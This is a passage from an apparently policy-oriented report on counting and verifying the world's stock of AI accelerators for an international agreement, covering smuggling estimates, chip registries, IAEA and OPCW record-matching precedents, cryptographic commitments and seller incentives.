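Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H200 counts as one and an older A100 as about a third. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch's data to put the world total at 20.2 million "chips", but the figure matches Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents.

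Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million (78%) to an owner. But the large data centres it has identified hold only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. Outsiders therefore know much more about who owns the hardware than about where it is. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more.

Sellers must keep their records for five years, and will soon be free to destroy some of those on older hardware, but this is a fairly small problem so far. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, less than 4% of the total for the four years to January 2026. Even if every seller destroyed its records for that first year as soon as the law allowed, the records for most of the hardware would survive. The share of computing power left without records would be smaller still, since much of that year's hardware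 was A100s.

A bigger problem is that many governments never recorded arrivals at all. Malaysia, for example, would have to find its opening stock by counting.

As sales grow, older chips make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired any hardware, chips sold before today would make up 40% of the world's AI computing power in one year, 16% in two years and 6% in three. But a hidden stock of 29,000 H200s could still complete the 100-day training run, however many newer chips there were elsewhere.

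### Chips that Google makes for itself

Google's own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), don't appear in Nvidia's ledger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's stock of them at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the world total, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The top of that range is 1.4 million H100-equivalents above the bottom, a gap nearly 50 times what the 100-day training run needs.

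The stock is also growing fast. Epoch estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. They were equivalent to 2 million H100s, about half of the earlier estimate for Google's entire TPU stock.

This gap is large but should be easy to close, because so few companies have the records. Broadcom knows what it shipped, and Google reportedly tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. A government could ask both companies for serial numbers and compare the lists. This will become harder as other companies buy TPUs. Anthropic, for example, planned to buy a large number in 2026.

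### Chinese accelerators

The production entry in the material balance is zero for most countries but one of the largest for China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produced 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Outside estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 for 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate it identified. Epoch's best estimate is now the same number. If the 2026 figure were twice the true number, the error would be 440,000 H100-equivalents, about 15 times what the 100-day training run needs.

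Epoch reached its 2026 figure by working out how many accelerators Huawei could supply with memory. It estimates that 750,000 will use a slower type of memory, probably made in China. Another 430,000 will use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in earlier, and 320,000 will use newer supplies, mostly Chinese.

Foreign companies' records could help check the figure of 430,000 Ascend 910C chips. A teardown of that model found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, and those companies' sales records could set an upper limit on how many 910Cs Huawei could have built. For most of the other chips, the evidence is in the files of Huawei and its Chinese suppliers, so an inventory would need China's cooperation.

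### Smuggled accelerators

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The report estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model covers two routes: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and sham cloud companies that buy large batches from server makers and send some of the chips on.

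Two later estimates also cover 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares its results with those of CNAS and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Each range in brackets is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2024 and 2025 | H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
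| ChinaTalk | – | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first began with indictments and news reports of diversion, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that reporters and investigators had detected about a quarter of the total, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For that assumption, it drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

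Two disputed cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged total. Epoch attributes 141,000 H100-equivalents to the Super Micro case, in which the prosecutors' figure for diverted servers was only $510 million out of $2.5 billion in sales. It attributes another 111,000 to Megaspeed, because Nvidia's inspectors catalogued about 86,000 of the 136,000 GPUs the company had imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia later said it had found the missing hardware in warehouses. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

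The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

Epoch averaged the two, which made the final range narrower than either. The true uncertainty is likely to be wider, because their errors are probably not independent. Both rely heavily on news reports, some of which probably describe the same chips. The agreement between the three organisations is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

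C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, company files and Southeast Asian trade data. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. Records like these can identify the actual user, which a seller's file on a front company can't. But they miss purchases that nobody wrote down, and C4ADS regards its own total as almost certainly too low.

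Even Epoch's lower figure of about 290,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for ten of the 100-day training runs at once. Each smuggled accelerator is also missing from China's inventory and may still be on Malaysia's. If an inspector in Shanghai read its serial number, both countries could correct their inventories.

### Located in one country, owned in a second, rented from a third

Even a complete set of serial numbers wouldn't determine which country some accelerators belong to. In 2025 Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks holding 2,304 Nvidia Blackwell chips from Aivres, a server maker in California, for about $100 million. Indosat installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal uncovered the deal, which lawyers considered legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to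 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export rules. Indosat's chief executive said all foreign customers, whether American or Chinese, went through the same regulatory process. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments.

Indosat itself has foreign parents. Ooredoo, a Qatari company, bought 65% of Indosat's predecessor in 2008, and the predecessor merged with Hutchison's business in 2022, according to Fortune's *Qatar Ooredoo, Nvidia, Nokia unveil multi-billion dollar AI compute platform* (2026). An inventory could therefore assign the chips to Indonesia, Qatar or China.

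The choice matters more for a much larger site on the Indonesian island of Batam. It belongs to the American company Oracle and holds about 84,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam*.

| Counting rule | Indosat's 2,304 chips | Oracle's site in Batam |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Indonesia | Indonesia |
| Owner's headquarters | Indonesia | United States |
| Headquarters of the owner's main parent | Qatar | United States |
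| User | China | Depends on Oracle's customers |

Location is the best basis for a national total. An accelerator can be in only one place at a time, inspectors can visit it there, and the local government has legal power over the building. If every country counted by location, each accelerator would be counted once. If Indonesia counted by location and Qatar by ownership, both would count Indosat's chips, and if they did the opposite, neither would.

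The drawback is that a country could stay under a limit by renting hardware abroad. Besides the Indosat case, Alibaba and ByteDance train models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). A limit on China's stock of hardware wouldn't cover that training, so a limit on training would have to apply to whoever uses the hardware, wherever it is.

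Counting by user is much harder, because several customers can share one accelerator in a day. The sensible unit is the accelerator-hour. If INF Tech used half of Indosat's chips around the clock for six months, it would have used about 5 million accelerator-hours. That figure would come from Indosat's bills, which Indosat has no commercial reason to show anyone else. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using computing power without some form of customer check.

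US export rules now use all three tests. Licences depend on the destination, and in June 2026 the government also moved to stop shipments to Chinese companies' units abroad (The Jakarta Post, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, 2026). The November rule added remote use. Indosat's chips have roughly seven times the processing performance that triggers that rule. If INF Tech still rents them, Indosat will presumably need a licence by 17 February 2027.

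The counting rule also affects estimates for whole countries. Epoch found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. It also found from customs records that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China. The two figures cover different periods, and customs records may include some smuggled chips, so the counting rule probably explains only part of the gap. But 5% of the world total is about a million H100-equivalents, so an agreement would need to settle the rule before the count began.

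### What the registry proposals add

Several groups have proposed an official registry of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements or ways to verify them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and five include both.

A location registry on its own contains only what owners choose to declare. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a typical one, in which owners or data-centre operators would tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and each sale would require an update with the new owner and location. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible within a year. That is believable for the database and the legal duty to report, but checking the entries would take longer.

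Production tracking provides a figure to compare with the declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that chip factories and suppliers report their volumes, specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs and shipping documents, and purchase and deployment data from large users. This proposal comes closest to the record matching described above.

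*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes extending reporting further down the supply chain, with producers, sellers and resellers all reporting transfers. Each advanced chip could also receive a unique identity during production, and later phases would add a chain of custody and random audits. Resellers' reports would be especially valuable because Nvidia's and the server makers' records often stop at the first or second sale.

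The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has the strictest rules. Countries would have 120 days to locate and list their larger clusters of chips and gather them into declared sites. They would have to give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips, even within one country, except in emergencies. They could destroy chips only under supervision, which would prevent the false retirements in the worked example.

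CNAS makes a more modest proposal, that the Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. The US government could start this without a treaty, but the notices would cover only chips outside the United States. According to Epoch's customs analysis, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States.

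| Proposed requirement | Source | Present commercial practice |
|---|---|---|
| Report production volumes to an outside body | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Nvidia publishes its sales in dollars |
| Report transfers by every reseller | *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Some distributors report resales to their supplier, often by part number |
| Register each chip's owner and location | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Operators keep private asset registers |
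| Give 14 days' notice of a move | Scher and colleagues | Domestic moves need no notice |
| Destroy chips only under supervision | Scher and colleagues | Owners can scrap chips without telling the maker |

The 120-day deadline is tight but may be realistic for most of the hardware. The United States would have to list around 14 million H100-equivalents, or about 120,000 a day. But five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and they could export much of the list from their own asset registers. The many smaller owners would be harder to reach. Scher and colleagues would monitor anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s, or two ordinary AI servers.

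Inspectors would struggle to find undeclared sites that small. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, because of their large cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much like other commercial buildings. The estimate rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that wanted to cheat could split the 29,000 H200s for the 100-day training run among four sites of about 9 megawatts each, and satellites might miss all of them. Training across four sites would be slower and harder, but the government might still think it worthwhile.

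A production record could show that hidden chips existed even if nobody could find the building that housed them. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so the number of chips made, minus retirements, should equal the sum of all national inventories. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rough version of this argument to suggest that about a million chips might be unaccounted for. Estimates based on revenue can't do much better, because a 1% error in a total of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips, enough for seven training runs.

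Serial numbers from the factories would remove most of that error, and only a few factories would have to supply them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and does most of the packaging, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory outside China. The registry could list each chip at the packaging stage, before Nvidia or Google receives it. To list chips that already exist, the registry would need to recover their serial numbers from old packing lists and build lists while the companies still have those records.

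## Giving a treaty body access to commercial records

A treaty binds only the governments that sign it, not the companies that own the packing lists and build lists. An international body can read Nvidia's or Dell's files only if a government makes the company hand them over or the company agrees to share them.

### From a company's files to a treaty body

Existing treaties mostly collect company data through governments. A national law requires companies to report to a government office, which compiles their reports into a declaration. The United States does this for the Chemical Weapons Convention. For chemicals that industry trades in bulk, it sends only national totals. A company can misreport, but its government has more control over what is declared, because it can change a figure, omit a site or send the declaration late.

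The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees that convention. Of the 102 countries that declared their past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline, according to the OPCW (2025). Even declarations made on time contain old information. The UK government sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, when a shipment from January 2024 was about 14 months old.

Companies could instead report directly to the treaty body, as some registry proposals would require. In the European Union, nuclear operators report to the European Commission, which passes the data on to the IAEA, so their national governments can't edit the figures before they reach the IAEA. But an international body can't normally fine a company, so it would still need national laws that make companies report. A government could repeal its law or forbid the disclosure.

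Voluntary disclosure needs no new law, so it could start soonest. But a company would choose what to include and could stop whenever the data became embarrassing.

Investigators can request the most detailed files, including emails, but only after somebody has become suspicious, and getting the files can take a long time. Singapore asked the United States in July 2025 for help with Super Micro's records and had received little 16 months later. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to avoid such delays by giving inspectors "timely access" to records. It also lets its technical body demand proof of who held the chips during a transfer.

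| Route | Who could refuse | Who could alter the data | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports to its government, which sends a declaration | Either, though the company would break national law | Either | Up to about 15 months if declarations are yearly |
| Company reports directly | The company if no law obliges it, or a government that forbids disclosure | The company | Days to months |
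| Voluntary disclosure | Whoever holds the data, at any time | Whoever holds the data | Their choice |
| Request during an investigation | The company or its government | Anyone who held the file before the request | Months or years |

Treaty rights don't help much if a government is determined to hide something. Syria amended its first chemical weapons declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites and activities with six warfare agents. By the end of 2024, the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. Throughout that year, Syria refused to let a separate team of investigators meet its officials or visit relevant places.

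### How the IAEA matches nuclear shipments

Countries with comprehensive safeguards agreements must report transfers of nuclear material to the IAEA, while nuclear-weapon states report them voluntarily, according to *Transit Matching for International Safeguards* (2014). The sender reports a shipment, the receiver reports a receipt, and the IAEA tries to match the two reports.

*Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) puts the workload at about 900,000 reported transactions a year, including about 500,000 transfers. Software matched roughly 95% of transfers within countries but only 25% of those between countries.

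That doesn't mean three-quarters of the material crossing borders was missing. The software can fail to match two reports because the receiver used a different batch name or entered its own measured weight instead of the sender's. A report may name a facility that has closed, or a ship may break down and return to port after its government has reported the export. With nuclear-weapon states, one side sometimes volunteers a report and the other doesn't.

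IAEA staff then try to match the reports by hand. They regularly send governments lists of unmatched transfers, some of which can remain unresolved for years. Gilligan and colleagues recommend that receivers first repeat the sender's figures and batch name, so that the software can pair the reports, and then submit any correction. They also want each government to have a permanent email address for these queries, because officials change jobs.

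The Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have added to their safeguards, sets different rules for exports of specialised nuclear equipment. The exporting government reports each item within 60 days of the end of the quarter, including its quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing government has to confirm the details only if the IAEA asks.

This is the closer precedent for accelerators, since it deals with separate pieces of equipment and calls for a location. However, the location given is only the intended one, much like that in an end-user statement, and by default there is no second report to compare it with.

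### Why chemical declarations disagree

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each government declares the year's total imports and exports of every listed chemical, by trading partner. The OPCW compares the two governments' figures for Schedules 2 and 3, which list chemicals that have industrial uses but could also help someone make weapons. It records a discrepancy if the figures differ by more than a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 and between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne for Schedule 2.

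The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the 2023 figures come from the OPCW.

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Of those, with a discrepancy | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 (71%) | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

*MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) says three-quarters of the declared transfers for 2023 had discrepancies, a slightly higher share than the OPCW's own numbers support. By either figure, the system's error rate is very high, and it barely improved in four years.

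The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists mostly mundane causes of discrepancies. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or declare litres as kilograms. "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. One government may count the weight of a whole mixture and another only the listed chemical in it. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. Exporters sometimes name a transit country as the destination, and governments can be unaware of goods in their own free ports.

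To resolve a discrepancy, the OPCW writes to both governments. Each checks its records and returns a form with the cause and any new figures. The OPCW then amends the declaration or, for a December shipment, deducts the quantity from both years' discrepancies. If both governments answer that they have checked and found no mistake, the discrepancy remains.

With so many innocent errors, a real diversion would be hard to notice. Suppose five of the 567 discrepancies in 2023 were diversions. An investigator with time to examine only 20, chosen at random, would have about a one-in-six chance of picking at least one of the five.

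Site inspections reveal more errors in the declarations. The OPCW inspected 200 industrial facilities in 2024 and recommended adding information to the declaration in 108 cases. Incorrect declarations also led to three other visits to plants that weren't subject to inspection.

A shared record of each shipment might prevent many of the trade discrepancies. In *MATCH 2.0 Enters Demonstration and Live Testing Phase*, Vestergaard, Lipnick and Pugh describe a prototype ledger that links the records of companies and national authorities while keeping the data confidential. The ledger would still depend on what the companies enter.

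### What carries over to accelerators

Accelerators should be much easier to match than chemicals or nuclear material. They have serial numbers, so nobody has to compare weights or guess which batch a receipt refers to.

Suppose Nvidia sells 5.4 million accelerators a year in servers of eight, and each server crosses one border. That would produce 675,000 pairs of reports a year. If software matched only 25% of them, as with foreign nuclear transfers, and each of the rest took a person ten minutes, the work would require about 50 full-time staff. If serial numbers raised the match rate to 99%, one person could do it.

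The chemical thresholds would be a poor model. If the treaty body ignored differences below 1,000 accelerators between any two countries, a government could leave 999 out of its declared imports from each of 30 trading partners. It would then have 29,970 undeclared accelerators, enough for the 100-day training run, and the treaty body would record no discrepancy.

Transit countries and free zones would cause the same problems for accelerators as they do for chemicals. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in an airport free trade zone were passing between two other countries under a false description. A treaty would have to specify who reports such goods.

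The two-report system is most useful when the exporter and importer have opposing interests. If China had agreed to a limit, it might want to understate its imports, but the United States would have a strong incentive to report every chip it had sent. The check doesn't work for Huawei's chips, which Chinese companies make and sell inside China, or when the exporter is an ally of the importer and willing to omit the same shipments. It also misses smuggled accelerators that neither government knows about.

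The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The agency learned from this and later began to use everything it could find out about a country. For accelerators, that would include electricity use, loan documents and repair shops' records as well as trade reports.

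Nuclear reporting is also easier to administer than chip reporting would be. Nuclear operators are few and licensed, so a government knows whom to contact about a bad report. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major chip distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describe the resellers below them as numerous smaller firms around the world. Governments would have to register those resellers before expecting reports from them.

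### What companies and governments stand to lose

Nvidia's sales records would be valuable to AMD or Huawei because they would show who is building data centres and how quickly. Server makers would worry about rival server makers seeing their records, and distributors would worry that suppliers might use theirs to approach customers directly.

Customer contracts often forbid suppliers from disclosing orders, but they usually make an exception for disclosures required by law. Suppliers may therefore prefer compulsory reporting to a voluntary scheme, which could put them in breach of contract.

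Liability is a more awkward objection, because a seller's responsibility for later diversion depends on what it knew. A company that assembled a complete history of each chip might learn of a diversion, or find warning signs that it would have to investigate. To encourage reporting, governments could agree in the treaty not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that made it. They could still prosecute the underlying sale using other evidence, although prosecutors would probably dislike the restriction.

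A list of sites could also help thieves, hackers or, in a war, an enemy choosing missile targets. The risk is limited for the largest commercial data centres, which satellites can find anyway, but much greater for small sites and military ones.

Governments would be especially reluctant to declare the accelerators that their armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Even if the declaration gave no addresses, a count of recent chips would help a rival estimate how much analysis or weapons design those agencies could do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats protecting models, data and code from theft as a basic requirement for verification. A list of serial numbers contains none of these, so it is less intrusive than monitoring what the chips compute. But an inspector who enters the building to check the list might see more than the host wants.

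China and the United States may also distrust each other's companies. China would be asked to accept a total based on the files of Nvidia, which is subject to American law and which Chinese regulators have accused of putting backdoors in its chips. The United States would have to rely on Huawei's files for Chinese production. Each country would want to check the records of the other's supplier against physical chips.

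### Totals, delays and outside auditors

Publishing national totals instead of lists would protect customers' names and addresses. But a total can be correct even when the records behind it are wrong. If an operator omits a site with 5,000 accelerators and counts another 5,000 twice, the total doesn't change. Totals are fine for publication, provided that someone trustworthy has seen those records.

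Delaying the release of records helps protect commercial secrets, because a customer's order is much less sensitive a year later, once the data centre is open. But location records may be out of date by the time they are released, since a company can dismantle a server hall and ship the contents abroad in a few weeks.

Auditors whom both sides accept could instead read the files in full on the company's premises and report only totals and problems. They wouldn't need to read every file. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final facility through contracts, freight papers and the receiving site's records. They rate such document checks as having low effectiveness on their own, because people can forge the papers. They also say that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments.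 A treaty could provide that cooperation, but it wouldn't prevent forgery.

If foreigners may not enter a military site, its operator could send the accelerators out to inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald describe a scheme in which the US government picks serial numbers at random and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office, where staff check them and send them back. A treaty body could do the same at a neutral office without learning the site's address.

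A smuggler who still had access to the chips might bring a few back before the deadline, since a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Under the scheme, the owner would also have to remove working modules from servers. That should be tolerable for a small sample, because data centres already replace failed modules.

### Fixing a record without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a company or government fix a record now and reveal parts of it later. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of the text changes the hash completely. With a good hash function, nobody can practically recover the text from the hash or find two texts with the same hash.

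Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a scheme for North Korea, which might refuse to give the United States a list of its nuclear sites because the list could also serve as a set of targets. For accelerators, it could work like this:

1. The operator writes a row for each accelerator, with its serial number, type, site and date.
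2. It adds a long random number to each row and hashes the two together. Without the random number, an outsider could hash every likely combination of serial number and data centre until one matched.
3. It hashes these results in pairs, then hashes the new results in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, called the root.
4. It gives the root to the treaty body and keeps the rows and random numbers secret.
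5. Months later, an inspector picks a row. The operator reveals that row, its random number and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the root.
6. The inspector recalculates the root. If it matches the one from step 4, the operator hasn't changed the row since then, and the inspector can go and look for the accelerator.

With four rows, the calculation is

root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)),

where H is the hash function and a, b, c and d are the hashes from step 2. To open the third row, the operator reveals the row, its random number, d and H(a, b). The inspector calculates c from the row, then H(c, d), then the root, and learns nothing about the contents of the other three rows. For 140,000 accelerators, the operator would have to supply only 18 extra hashes, which take up less than 600 bytes.

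An inspector who picks from the committed rows will never find an accelerator that the operator left out. Philippe and colleagues deal with omissions by giving every place in the country a row, even if nothing is there. Covering North Korea with points roughly a mile apart takes 151,200 rows. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open that row. If the row was empty, a special inspection would follow.

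An accelerator registry could have a row for every serial number the factories have issued. An inspector who found a serial number in a Shanghai loan file could then ask China to open the matching row. If the row was empty, China would have to explain why the chip wasn't in its inventory.

The record also needs to be updated when accelerators move. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a "passport" for each warhead in which every new entry includes a hash of the previous one. The owner can't change an old entry without detection, because the hash in the next entry would no longer match. Each update includes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the move obeyed the treaty's rules without revealing where the warhead went.

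In Perry's tests, a computer took about 37 minutes to prepare each proof and less than 25 milliseconds to check it. If proofs for accelerators took as long, preparing the first entries for 5.4 million new accelerators a year would require about 380 computers running continuously. These would cost little compared with the data centres themselves.

The commitment guarantees only that nobody has changed the record. If Aperia had committed to its end-user statements in 2023, the treaty body could now use the hashes to confirm that Aperia had promised to use the servers itself, but not to check whether it had kept that promise.

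Perry accepts that any such system depends on accurate data, but argues that the United States and Russia have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases correct. A mislaid warhead might end up with terrorists, and a rival's satellites might expose a false entry. A data-centre operator also wants to know where its expensive hardware is, but its motive is weaker. A seller has little reason to keep its records correct once the customer has paid.

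Lying would be harder if Nvidia, the server maker and the operator each committed to their records by submitting a separate root before learning which rows the inspectors would compare. To deceive the inspectors, they would have to agree in advance on a false story for every missing chip.

Inspections would also limit the secrecy. If a military site holds 1% of a country's accelerators and inspectors open 59 random rows, there is a 45% chance that at least one row will reveal the site. Governments would probably insist on a different procedure for rows covering military sites, such as bringing the chips to a neutral office.

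The parties would have to keep the original files and random numbers for as long as the agreement lasted, because a hash is useless without the original text. The hash functions may also weaken with age, as the older SHA-1 did. Perry combines American and Russian functions so that the record stays secure as long as either one does, and neither government has to trust the other's function. An agreement with China could include a Chinese function in the same way.

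### When the seller writes the evidence

A supplier produces much of the evidence about sales it profits from. A supplier that finds a buyer's chips are missing may lose a customer and attract an investigation.

US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of an illegal export. Consider a seller whose profit is a fraction g of the price, and who would lose the sale by asking awkward questions. If it cares only about money and expects the maximum penalty, it gains from not asking when

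chance of a penalty < g ÷ 2.

The chance would have to be below 5% for a server maker with a 10% margin, but only below 35% for a chip designer with a 70% margin. The same penalty therefore deters the designer much less, even though the designer is in the best position to start an inventory.

The calculation leaves out prison, damage to the company's reputation and the possible loss of its right to export. It also assumes the seller has no other buyer. In a shortage, Nvidia could refuse a suspicious customer and sell the same chips to someone else, so keeping honest records would cost it little. The temptation to falsify them should be greatest when supply catches up with demand, or when a customer offers far more than anyone else.

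A salesperson may be tempted even when the company isn't, because the other buyer could be a colleague's customer. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that people connected with sales pushed to release orders that compliance staff had put on hold.

Evidence from other industries suggests that it matters who employs the auditor. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that a global clothing brand got better audits of its suppliers' factories when it used its own staff, who recorded more violations. This may not hold for Nvidia inspecting its own customers, because they pay Nvidia, while the brand was paying the factories it inspected.

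In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes requiring importers of some goods to hire an audit firm accredited by the US Commerce Department. The seller would no longer do the inspection, but an importer could still choose the most lenient firm, so the department would have to check the auditors' work closely. Salehi (2026) reports in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that an internal audit found the department's own officials weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

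Employees could provide another check. An article in Lawfare proposes rewarding people who report illegal exports, including staff at server makers, distributors and data centres, with money from penalties on violators. A warehouse worker might see colleagues moving labels onto replica servers, which sales records would not show. But rewards also attract false reports, and an employee in a country that is breaking the agreement would take a serious personal risk by reporting it.

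It would be safer for the treaty body to choose the auditors and pay them from a charge on every accelerator sold. A charge of $10 on each of 5.4 million accelerators a year would raise $54 million, or about 0.03% of their price. The seller would still supply its records, but neither the seller nor the buyer could replace an auditor who found something wrong.
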